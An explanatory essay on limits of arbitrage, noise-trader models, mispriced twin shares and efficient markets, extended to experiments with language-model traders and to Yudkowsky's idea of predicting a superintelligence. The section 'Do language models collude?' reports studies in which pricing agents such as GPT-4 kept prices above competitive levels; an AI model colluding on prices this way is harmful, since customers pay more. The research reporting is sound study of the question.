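*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) presents a model in which this risk alone keeps a price wrong. Two assets each pay the same certain dividend every period forever. If the dividend is 0.05 and the interest rate is 5%, both assets have a fundamental value of 1. People can always exchange one unit of the first asset, called the safe asset, for one unit of goods, or the reverse, so its price stays at 1. The supply of the other asset is fixed, so its price depends on what buyers will pay.

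Everyone invests for a single period, buying assets when young and selling them all to the next generation when old, then spending the money. Informed investors know the exact odds for next period's price. Noise traders all misjudge that price by the same random amount, which changes from one generation to the next. The shared error matters because if their errors about many small assets were unrelated, informed investors could spread their money across those assets and face little risk.

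Nobody knows what mood the next generation of noise traders will be in. This is noise trader risk, and it affects the price as follows:

price = 1 + *n* × (*e* − *m*) ÷ (1 + *r*) + *n* × *m* ÷ *r* − 2 × *γ* × *n*² × *v* ÷ (*r* × (1 + *r*)²)

Here *n* is the share of investors who are noise traders, *e* is their error this period, *m* is their average error, *v* is the variance of their errors, *r* is the interest rate and *γ* measures everyone's dislike of risk.

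- The 1 is the fundamental value.
- The term with *e* − *m* is the effect of today's mood. The price rises when noise traders are more optimistic than usual.
- The term with *m* ÷ *r* is the effect of lasting optimism or pessimism.
- The last term is a discount. Investors pay less for the asset because they don't know what mood they will have to sell into.

If half of investors are noise traders, their errors average zero with a variance of 0.01, and *γ* is 1, the discount is 2 × 0.25 × 0.01 ÷ (0.05 × 1.1025), or 0.091. On average, the asset sells for about 9% less than it is worth, even though its dividends are certain and noise traders are pessimistic no more often than they are optimistic.

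The table shows what happens when noise traders make a typical error in either direction. There is one unit of the asset per investor.

| Noise traders' error | Price | Units held by each informed investor |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.862 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.909 | 1 |
| +0.10 | 0.957 | −10 |

In the last row, informed investors sell the asset short, meaning they borrow units, sell them and plan to buy them back for less. They do this even though the price is already below the fundamental value, because they expect a price of 0.909 next period. Their trading steadies the price, but around 0.91 instead of 1.

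An investor who never had to sell could ignore price swings. Buying at 0.909 would earn a certain 5.5% a period instead of 5%, and enough such investors would push the price up to fundamental value. De Long and colleagues accept that prices approach fundamental value as investors' horizons lengthen. They defend their assumption of short horizons by noting that clients often judge fund managers on recent performance. The discount also depends on the square of the share of noise traders, so it falls to about 2% if noise traders make up a quarter of investors.

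### When do noise traders earn more?

Friedman expected noise traders to earn less than the people they trade with. In this model, the difference in returns is the difference in how much of the risky asset each group holds, multiplied by what a unit earns above the interest rate. If *P* is the variance of the price, a noise trader holds *e* ÷ (2*γP*) more units than an informed investor, and each unit is expected to earn an extra 2*γP* − *n* × *e*. Multiplying these, averaging over all moods and substituting for *P* gives:

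noise traders' average advantage = *m* − (1 + *r*)² × (*m*² + *v*) ÷ (2 × *γ* × *n* × *v*)

Noise traders have to be optimistic on average to earn more than traders who know better, because only optimism leads them to hold more of the asset and collect more of the reward for bearing its risk. But too much optimism lowers their returns by raising the price they pay. Their timing is also bad, since they buy most when other noise traders are buying.

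The condition for noise traders to earn more is easiest to meet when their average error equals the standard deviation of their errors. Even then, they earn more only if *γ* × *n* × (standard deviation) is greater than (1 + *r*)². In the example, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 1.10, so noise traders earn less however optimistic they are. To reverse this, investors would have to be about 22 times as risk-averse, and the asset's average price would then be roughly zero. With smaller errors the price would stay positive, but investors would have to be even more risk-averse.

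The result is therefore possible when dividends are certain, but only with rather extreme numbers. It is much easier to get when dividends are risky too. If there are very few noise traders, their advantage is *m*, but most of that advantage is the ordinary reward for holding more of a risky asset, which is less surprising.

Higher average returns also don't guarantee survival, as the gambler who bet 40% each round showed. But De Long and colleagues suggest that noise traders may persist because newcomers copy whoever has recently earned the most. A pension fund choosing a manager, for example, might credit the manager's skill for returns that came from a lucky risk. If newcomers accounted for the risk behind those returns, noise traders would dwindle unless enough new ones kept arriving.

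### Losing clients at the worst time

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gave a more concrete reason for traders' short horizons. Most people who know enough to spot a mispricing are investing other people's money, and their clients can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgment.

"The Limits of Arbitrage" starts with a trade that looks nearly riskless. Suppose contracts for the same German bonds cost 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the prices converge, the trader makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, that exchange immediately demands another 5,000. A trader who can't raise the money has to close the position at a loss.

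Their model has three periods and an asset worth 1. Arbitrageurs know this value, and everyone will know it in period 3. In period 1, pessimistic noise traders offer only 0.7 for the entire supply, and arbitrageurs invest all of the 0.2 they manage, so the price is 0.9. In period 2, noise traders become more pessimistic and offer 0.6. The price then depends on how much money arbitrageurs still have.

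| Response of funds to the loss | Arbitrageurs' funds in period 2 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients replace all losses | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| Clients neither add nor withdraw money | 0.171 | 0.77 |
| Funds fall by 1.2% for each 1% loss | 0.164 | 0.76 |
| Funds fall by 2% for each 1% loss | 0.120 | 0.72 |

The third row is Shleifer and Vishny's own example. Most of the extra fall in price there comes from the arbitrageurs' losses, and withdrawals add only a little. Withdrawals matter much more in the last row, where arbitrageurs have to sell a quarter of their holdings. They sell even though the profit from buying and waiting until period 3 has risen from 11% to 39%.

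Arbitrageurs who anticipate this hold back some cash, which makes the first price less accurate too. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, they do so when the chance of deeper pessimism exceeds 35%. At 50%, they invest only 0.174 at first, and the price in period 1 is 0.874 instead of 0.9.

Shleifer and Vishny argue that other investors rarely step in quickly to buy the bargain, because arbitrageurs specialize and outsiders seldom have the knowledge or reputation needed. Funds can forbid withdrawals for a year or more, but clients then risk being stuck with a bad manager. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* models this trade-off and finds that such restrictions reduce the problem without removing it. It estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, and that the figure falls to 0.8 points among those who survive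 the first year.

### Riding a bubble

In both of these models, arbitrageurs have too little money or are too risk-averse to correct the price. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) showed that a bubble can last even when informed traders have enough money to burst it and don't mind risk.

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, overexcited investors keep a share price rising quickly after its fundamental value has stopped growing as fast. Informed traders notice this one after another. Nobody knows when the bubble began, so a trader who has just noticed it can't tell how many others already have. The bubble bursts once a certain fraction of informed traders have sold.

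A trader who sells too early misses further gains, and one who sells too late is caught in the crash. The best policy is to stay in the market as long as:

chance of a crash × share of the price that would be lost < growth of the price above the interest rate

If the price is growing 2 percentage points a month faster than the interest rate and a crash would halve it, an informed trader should keep holding the asset until the chance of a crash in the coming month reaches 4%.

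If all traders knew when a bubble would end, they would try to sell just before then, which would move the end earlier and earlier until there was no bubble. This reasoning fails when traders don't know how many others noticed the bubble before them. Suppose the price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than fundamental value, a bubble has about a 10% chance of starting each year, and it takes three years for enough traders to notice it that their selling would burst it. Each trader then waits about eight months after noticing before selling. The bubble lasts about 3.7 years, and the price just before the crash is roughly twice the fundamental value.

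Because traders have to sell together to burst a bubble, news unrelated to the company's value can cause a crash if everyone treats it as a signal to sell. If too few traders respond, those who sold learn that the bubble began more recently than they feared, and they buy back in.

The weakest part of the model is its treatment of the price. Overexcited investors absorb all sales at the going price until the bubble bursts, so informed traders can't see one another selling. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledge that they did not fully explain how the price forms. In a real market, a gradual slowdown might reveal the selling.

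They also describe two fund managers who faced this choice during the internet bubble. Stanley Druckenmiller of the Quantum Fund knew that technology stocks were overpriced but expected the boom to last longer, and he resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. The Tiger fund refused to buy such stocks and closed because its returns lagged. These stories fit the theory, but two well-known failures are weak evidence of how most informed investors behaved. Economists still teach the models, and Franzoni (2026) recommends all three papers in the lecture slides *Limits of Arbitrage*.

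### Shares in the same company at different prices

It is usually hard to prove that a price is wrong, because nobody knows the fundamental value for certain. But economists sometimes know what the ratio of two prices should be.

Royal Dutch, a Dutch company, and Shell, a British one, combined their businesses in 1907 but kept separate shares. They split the group's interests 60:40, so Royal Dutch as a whole should have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell. According to *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003), the average gap between the actual and correct ratios was 9.5% from 1980 to 1995 and 8.5% from 1996 to 2002. Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch pair, had gaps of similar size. Neither taxes nor differences in how easily the shares traded seem to explain these gaps.

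The gaps also moved in a way that suggests local investors made the same errors. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* cites a 1999 article by Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora, who found that each twin's returns were correlated with the market where it traded most. The mispricing continued after the article was published. From September 1999 to 2002, the average gap fell to 4.7% for Royal Dutch and Shell but was still 8.1% for Unilever.

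The mining companies Rio Tinto and BHP Billiton each had a British and an Australian twin, and the twins traded at different prices. Each twin also had certificates in New York that investors could exchange for the original shares, and these cost almost exactly the same as the shares. This comparison helps isolate the cause, because traders eliminated the gap when they could convert one asset into the other, but not when they could only wait for the prices to meet.

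A trader can run out of money while waiting for the gap to close. Suppose a fund with $100 of its own money buys $1,000 worth of the cheaper twin and sells short $1,000 worth of the other. If the gap widens by 10 percentage points, the fund loses about $100, all of its own money. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had a $2.3 billion position in Royal Dutch and Shell when it collapsed in 1998, and it lost money on it when the gap widened sharply. The companies merged their shares on 20 July 2005, according to Shell's *Share unification information archive*. An investor who made the same trade in 1998 with no debts and no impatient clients could have waited until then.

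De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk (2009), in *The risk and return of arbitrage in dual-listed companies*, calculated the returns from betting that the prices of twin shares would converge. Simple trading rules earned up to almost 10% a year after adjusting for trading costs, required deposits and the general risk of the stock market. But nobody could predict when the prices would converge, and large losses were frequent.

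Closed-end funds provide similar evidence. These funds own ordinary shares, but investors can get their money back only by selling their stake to someone else, not by returning it to the fund. A fund should be worth as much as the shares it owns, yet many funds have sold for much less, with discounts of 20% to 30% in the early 1970s. De Long and colleagues point out that discounts on different funds tend to move together, as their theory requires. Discounts also narrow when a fund announces that it will let investors withdraw at full value, which removes the risk of having to sell at a bad time. De Long and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't explain why investors don't break up every discounted fund immediately.

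### Palm and 3Com

Noise trader risk can't explain every mispricing. In March 2000, 3Com sold 5% of its handheld computer subsidiary, Palm, to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its shareholders within the year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. One 3Com share therefore amounted to about 1.5 Palm shares plus a stake in 3Com's other business, which was profitable and held more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

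*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) reports that Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $145. It closed at $81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth −$63 a share, or about −$22 billion in total. Newspapers explained the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for months.

The usual risks of arbitrage were small here. An investor who bought 3Com and sold Palm short didn't have to worry about how handheld computers would sell, and the planned handover set a date by which the mispricing had to end. The main remaining risk was that the handover would be canceled.

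Short sellers struggled to find Palm shares to borrow. Only 5% of the company was on the market, and borrowing those shares was extremely expensive or impossible. Without enough short sellers, the price depended on the most enthusiastic buyers. They paid more than $2.5 billion for Palm shares they could have bought more cheaply through 3Com.

There were other cases like Palm. Lamont and Thaler looked for every case from 1995 to 2000 in which a parent company sold a small part of a subsidiary and promised to hand over the rest. They found 18, and in six of them the parent was clearly worth less than its stake in the subsidiary. All six involved technology companies during a boom, so the sample shows that large, obvious errors can happen but not how common they are.

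Even when short sellers can borrow shares, losses may force them to close their positions before the price falls. In January 2021, small investors, many of them encouraging one another on Reddit, helped push the price of the video game retailer GameStop from less than $20 to more than $300. Hedge funds had sold short a large fraction of the company's stock. As the price rose, some had to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price higher still. Melvin Capital, one of these funds, lost more than half of its value that month. There was no related stock to compare GameStop's price with, so the episode is weaker evidence than Palm that the price was wrong, but it is clear evidence of how dangerous it can be to bet against a price.

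### Does a wrong price mean the market is inefficient?

Defenders of efficient markets can accept most of this. Fama wrote in 1991 that a market is efficient if its errors are no larger than the cost of finding and trading on them. By that standard, the market for Palm was efficient, because almost nobody could profit from the wrong price even though everyone could see it. Lamont and Thaler agree that there was no exploitable opportunity, but they object that the price was still wildly wrong.

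The two sides are partly answering different questions. Fama's standard, whether wrong prices can be exploited, is the right one for someone deciding whether to pay a fund manager to beat the market. But someone using share prices to judge which companies deserve more capital needs the prices to be correct. An investor who concluded from Palm's price that handheld computers were worth more than all of 3Com would have been badly misled, even if the error was hard to profit from.

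The defense is less convincing for Royal Dutch and Shell. Traders could bet on the gap, and de Jong and colleagues' rules made money on average after costs. That profit may have been fair payment for the risk of large losses, but the risk came from other traders' changing opinions, because both shares were claims on the same oil business. If every remaining profit counts as payment for some risk, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a market is inefficient.

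Arbitrage therefore lets an outsider predict a range for the price, not a single figure. The range is very narrow if traders can convert one asset into another, as with the New York certificates. It is wider if they have to wait for the prices to meet, and wider still if they can't borrow the overpriced asset. An outsider can check these conditions without knowing what any trader believes. But within the range, the price depends on the mood of the noise traders, and even the best-informed investors in De Long and colleagues' model can't predict how that mood will change.

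## Do markets of AI traders behave as the theory predicts?

In a double auction, people who know only their own reservation prices usually reach the equilibrium, and constrained random bidders capture most of the gains from trade. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to have done worse than random bidders in several experiments, even though they can read a market's history and plan ahead. The results depended heavily on which model the researchers used.

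### Smith's market with language models

Struski and colleagues gave the cards from Smith's first test to three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Theory again predicted six trades at $2.00. All 22 traders in a market used the same model. The researchers ran ten markets per model, each lasting five rounds.

On each turn, a computer picked a trader at random and asked it for a bid or an ask. The trader could see its own card, the best current bid and ask, and every earlier offer and trade. A round lasted up to 300 turns.

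| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Dispersion, rounds 1 and 5 | Efficiency, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6%, 11.7% | 79%, 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7%, 28.1% | 83%, 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1%, 15.6% | 47%, 67% |
| Smith's students | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8%, 3.5% | not reported |

None of the models fully converged. GPT-5.4 mini came closest, and its efficiency never fell from one round to the next. The larger GPT-5.4 captured only 36% to 67% of the possible gains, depending on the round.

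GPT-5.4 did badly because its traders closed the gap between the best bid and the best ask too slowly. Suppose the best bid is $1.50, the best ask is $2.50, and a buyer values a unit at $3.00. The buyer could gain 50 cents by accepting the ask, but GPT-5.4's traders usually raised the bid by one cent instead. Closing a $1 gap that way takes about 100 turns, a third of the round, so time often ran out before willing buyers and sellers had traded. Gemini's traders typically accepted an offer once the gap was about 50 cents.

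Missing trades probably explain only part of the lost gains. In round three, GPT-5.4 averaged three trades and captured 56% of the possible gains, while three trades between the best-placed buyers and sellers would have captured 80%.

More turns would probably have produced more trades. Struski and colleagues accept this but point out that a slow market loses gains from trade and gives less reliable prices in the meantime. They also describe a 2024 study in which Jia and Yuan reran Smith's experiments with language models and reported no convergence. Struski and colleagues used different models, averaged over repeated runs and required each new offer to improve on the current best one.

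### Why random bidders may do better

Gode and Sunder's constrained random bidders averaged 98.7% efficiency, well above any of these models, but the comparison is rough. They used different values and costs, and in two of their markets even bidders who could trade at a loss scored 90%. Poor trades can lower efficiency further with Smith's cards. If every buyer traded with the seller whose card shows the same price, nobody would lose money but the group would gain nothing. The random bidders also had 30 seconds of computer time per round, enough for many bids, while 300 turns is only about 14 per trader.

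Even so, random bidders might do better because they often accept good offers by accident. A random buyer with a value of $3.00 is as likely to bid $2.50 as $1.51, whereas a buyer that always raises the bid by a cent accepts an offer only when the gap between bid and offer has almost closed. Gode and Sunder showed that a market can be efficient when its traders have no strategy, but not that it will be efficient whatever strategy they use. Their rules prevent traders from making a loss but don't require them to accept profitable offers.

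*Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compares a language model with random bidders in the same market. The simulation had ten households with spare solar power and ten that wanted to buy it. Sellers could always sell to the electricity grid for 10 cents a unit, and buyers could always buy from it for 20 cents. In each of 100 rounds, every household named one price, and everyone who traded did so at the same price.

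Households using GPT-5 mini traded more electricity than random bidders throughout. This market is hard for random bidders because they get only one bid per round. If they choose bids evenly between 10 and 20 cents, only about half will trade.

The price, however, rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end, while Lotfi and colleagues' theory predicted 15. They explain that sellers kept asking for more because buyers kept accepting anything below 20. But supply and demand were equal in this market, so any price between 10 and 20 cents would clear it. A price of 18 cents is therefore consistent with competitive equilibrium, even though it gives sellers 80% of the gains from trade.

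### Forecasting models and bubbles

The failures in Smith's market came from bargaining. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) removed bargaining by repeating Hommes's forecasting experiment with 15 language models. Six copies of one model replaced the six people in each market, a computer again did the trading, and the fundamental value was still 60. The researchers counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

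- Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini kept the price at 60 or very close to it.
- OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Ai2's OLMO-Think formed a bubble in every run. Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of runs. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment had formed one.
- The other seven models formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

Markets with six copies of the same model usually turned out the same way each time, but mixed markets did not. The researchers ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of those models formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. About half of the runs produced a bubble, sometimes after 25 fairly calm rounds. The runs differed only in the random numbers used to generate the models' answers, so knowing which models were in the market was not enough to predict whether there would be a bubble.

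Saxena and colleagues also put one copy of Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini first predicted 60, then followed the trend, which earns more points during a bubble. It averaged 536 points a round out of a possible 1,300, while the Qwen models averaged 388. It did this partly by trying to predict the other models' forecasts, which made the bubbles rise and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously. It earned only 320 points, and the bubbles took longer to form.

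Language models can also steady prices. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite traded alongside noise traders. The larger the models' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to fundamental value. But the noise traders' random trades averaged zero, so they created no trend for a model to follow.

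### Why do the asset experiments disagree?

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models mostly price assets rationally. Their traders bought and sold a share that paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round, while cash earned 5% interest. After 30 rounds, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. These terms kept the share's fundamental value at 14 throughout. Prices typically differed from this value by about 0.7 in markets of 20 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traders, and by about 5 in markets of GPT-3.5 traders, the least accurate of the models. The average price in 19 human markets differed from it by about 21.

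In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) used almost the same design with 14 models and reported bubbles much like those in markets of human traders. The AI traders expected recent price increases to continue, and the price tended to rise after a round with more bids than offers, as it had in Smith, Suchanek and Williams's markets.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a bubble. Ouyang and Sui counted any price above 14 as a bubble, whereas by Saxena and colleagues' standard the price would have had to exceed 70. Even the least accurate model Ouyang and Sui tested, Llama 3.1 70B, typically missed the fundamental value by about 11, roughly half the error in Henning and colleagues' human markets.

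The task matters too. Traders who know that someone will buy back their shares for 14 have a clear reason not to pay much more than that near the end. Saxena and colleagues' forecasters had no buyback date, and they earned money when their forecasts matched the price, whether or not the price made sense.

But these differences can't explain why the same models did worse in Ouyang and Sui's markets than in Henning and colleagues'. The typical error was 4.3 instead of 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 5.3 instead of 0.9 for GPT-4o. Ouyang and Sui told their traders that the share was always worth exactly 14, which should have made the errors smaller. Chance may be part of the reason, since Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model.

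Small changes in the instructions may be another part. Ouyang and Sui enlarged bubbles by telling every trader to chase momentum, and shrank them by telling traders to focus on fundamental value. The average price was about 17 without these instructions, 22 with the momentum instruction and 15 with the fundamental-value instruction. Nobody could give all the traders in a human market the same new habit so quickly.

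### Do language models collude?

Firms also use software to set prices, and economists worry that it could learn to collude. Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level through a spoken or unspoken understanding that nobody will undercut the others. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms. The researchers told each copy to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The copies could not communicate, but they saw past prices and could leave notes for themselves. They soon charged more than the competitive price and mentioned a fear of price wars in their notes.

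*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended this design to four firms and four models. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which no firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 1.33. The price that maximized the firms' combined profit was 2.05. At that price each firm earned 0.20 a round, compared with 0.08 at the competitive price. But a firm that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others kept theirs at 2.05 would earn 0.34, so each firm was strongly tempted to undercut the others.

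The table shows the results when all four firms used the same model. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured the last 50 rounds. The third column is the share of the possible extra profit that the firms captured, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the highest combined profit.

| Model | Average price | Extra profit captured | Runs in which prices settled |
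|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

When each firm used a different model, the firms captured only 2% of the extra profit. But mixing models did not always lower prices. Two Gemini firms and two Claude firms together captured 92%, more than all-Gemini or all-Claude groups did.

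In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most and GPT the least. Gemini, which tended to hold prices up, earned less than Claude and DeepSeek because they slightly undercut it and took its customers. If sellers switched to whichever model earned the most, they would end up using DeepSeek, and prices might fall.

The prices language models set also depend on the information they are given. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Simpler learning programs usually ended up near the competitive price, though some needed millions of rounds. Language models kept prices high when they were given the full history of both firms' prices. Competition between them pushed prices down when they were given only a summary of their own results and revised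 their strategy every 25 or 50 rounds. In further tests, hiding the rival's price and summarizing the history had the largest effects, although individual runs varied widely.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did.

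### High prices without collusion

Agrawal and colleagues (2025) looked for collusion in double auctions between language models. According to Struski and colleagues, Agrawal's team saw evidence of it in high prices combined with sellers cutting their asks by only a cent at a time. Struski and colleagues think this inference is unreliable, because their own traders also moved a cent at a time and prices in some of their markets stayed above $2.00, although nothing suggested that sellers were cooperating. A high price is a sign of collusion only if traders who aren't colluding would reach the competitive price, and these models often didn't.

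In Lee's experiment, GPT-5 nano charged the highest prices of the four models, but its firms earned less than they would have by competing, because customers stopped buying. Its notes were mostly reminders to stay close to the other firms' prices and almost never mentioned cooperation, so prices drifted across the whole market. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all four firms stayed at 3.00, the price they had each happened to choose in the first round. They earned about 0.03 each, less than half the competitive profit. Their notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, so a model's own explanation is also weak evidence.

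A better test is whether sellers punish a rival who undercuts them, because in the usual theory of collusion the threat of punishment deters undercutting. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini firms responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. Their high prices therefore seem to have depended less on punishment than on most firms having stopped changing their prices.

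This distinction matters in law because competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, but customers pay the high price either way.

### Would stronger models come closer to the theory?

The models in these experiments are older or smaller than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Lee deliberately used the cheapest version from each company, and Henning and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier.

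In the asset markets, better models often priced more accurately. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest error in Ouyang and Sui's single-model markets, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B missed fundamental value by only about 0.2. But accuracy may not improve steadily as models get better. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from mid-level models, because weak models don't extrapolate trends well enough to form a bubble and the strongest work out the fundamental value. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

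In Smith's market, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better than GPT-5.4, though Struski and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. The smaller model may have done better because the two kinds of market reward different behavior. A forecaster can calculate the fundamental value, but a trader in Smith's market can't calculate the equilibrium, and the group does best if its members accept slightly smaller profits to trade in time. A model that bargains harder may be less likely to do that.

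Stronger models are also harder to test, because their training data may include descriptions of the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 identified the original study and its main result when Saxena and colleagues showed them the instructions. Even so, o3 formed bubbles. But when GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash predict 60, it is hard to tell how much they are reasoning about the market rather than recalling the study.

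## Can a superintelligence be predicted the way an efficient market can?

A superintelligence is an AI that is better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Nobody could work through such a system's reasoning in advance, but some writers on AI argue that people could still predict something about it. They compare it to a share price, which economists can describe without knowing what any trader thinks. The comparison relies on the efficient-market hypothesis, which claims less than its name suggests.

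### What an efficient price rules out

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, noted that the usual definition of an efficient market, one whose prices "fully reflect" the available information, is too general to test. Economists therefore test a statement about averages instead:

average of (actual return − fair return), given what is already known = 0

The fair return is what investors require for waiting and bearing risk. An efficient price may turn out to be badly wrong, but nobody can tell from existing information whether it is too high or too low.

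Suppose a contract pays the December price of a ton of wheat, which is equally likely to be 200 or 300. Ignoring interest and risk, the contract costs 250 today. Tomorrow's weather report will raise the chance of the higher price to 70% or lower it to 30%, so the contract will cost 270 or 230. The two reports must be equally likely, because if traders expected the report to raise the price on average, they would already be paying more than 250. In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965), the economist Paul Samuelson proved a general version of this result, in which past price changes do not help predict the next one.

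The hypothesis still allows some kinds of prediction. A share with a 90% chance of rising by 1 and a 10% chance of falling by 9 has an average change of zero, so someone who always bets on a rise will win nine times out of ten but make no money on average. The hypothesis also allows traders to predict that next week will be turbulent, but not which way prices will move on average.

### Every test needs a theory of fair returns

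Suppose shares in small companies earn 12% a year on average and shares in large ones earn 8%. The market may be underpricing small companies, or investors may require an extra 4 percentage points because small companies are riskier. To tell which, a researcher needs a theory of fair returns, and if that theory is wrong, an efficient market can look inefficient.

Fama (1991), the sequel to *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls this the joint-hypothesis problem. Fama describes studies that could predict as much as 40% of the variance of returns over two to ten years. He leans toward the view that fair returns rise and fall with business conditions, but accepts that irrational bubbles could produce the same pattern.

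The problem matters less over short periods. A share with a fair return of 10% a year should earn about 0.8% in a month, and no plausible theory of risk would make 10% a fair monthly return. That makes momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising for a while, hard to attribute to risk. In The Joe Walker Podcast's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama calls momentum one of the embarrassments of market efficiency, because it moves from share to share too quickly to be a reward for risk.

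### Why prices can't reflect everything

Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) showed that prices can't be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If prices revealed everything, traders who paid for information would do no better than those who just looked at the price, so they would stop paying. Prices would then reveal nothing, and it would be worth paying for information again.

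In their model, the supply of an asset varies randomly, so a high price can mean either good news or scarcity. Traders buy information until its benefit just covers its cost. At that point:

share of the information that the price fails to reveal = (e^(2 × *a* × *c*) − 1) ÷ *n*

Here *a* is the traders' dislike of risk, *c* is the cost of the information, and *n* is the quality of the information, which is the variance in the asset's return that it explains divided by the variance that it doesn't. If *a* × *c* is 0.05 and *n* is 1, the price doesn't reflect about 10.5% of what informed traders know. Halving the cost reduces this to 5.1%.

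The formula does not depend on how much supply varies. If the random swings in supply doubled and enough uninformed traders remained to switch, twice as many traders would buy information, and the price would reveal exactly as much as before.

Fama accepts the argument and calls the extreme version of his hypothesis "surely false". In Grossman and Stiglitz's market, informed traders can predict some errors in the price that other traders can't. A price can therefore be efficient for some traders and not for others. On the podcast, Fama likewise says the market is efficient for almost everybody but not for company insiders.

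### From prices to minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, extended this idea from prices to minds. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives two definitions:

- An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors.
- An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a better plan for achieving its goals than the one it chooses.

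Both definitions apply within a domain, such as chess or share prices. The article's example of epistemic efficiency is an estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence wouldn't get the exact number, but you shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10% too high. If you know a reason it would overestimate, the superintelligence can take that reason into account too.

The article illustrates instrumental efficiency with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone predicts that the AI will follow a plan that yields a million paperclips, and you can think of one that yields two million, you have reason to doubt the prediction. The AI might not follow your plan either, because yours may have a hidden flaw or the AI may know a better one. But it should do at least as well as the best plan you can find, so you can predict a minimum for its results without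 predicting its actions.

Markets are evidence only for the epistemic half of this idea. Arbital acknowledges that asset markets have no equivalent of instrumental efficiency, because prices don't choose between plans. For example, nobody knows how to get a good design for a nuclear power plant by spending a hundred million dollars on trading. It also says that instrumentally efficient agents are known only in very limited domains, so the best examples come from games.

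### Predicting the winner without the moves

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict either player's moves. For either player, he would guess the best move he could see. But he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can't predict each turn, but can predict that they will get there.

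Chess ratings make this kind of prediction precise:

weaker player's expected share of the points = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal uses chess ratings to estimate their own chance of winning as 1 in 500 against a master rated 2200 and 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853. By the same formula, Carlsen would get about 1.8% of the points against the program Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, counting a draw as half a point. titotal warns that these estimates are crude when the rating gap is very large.

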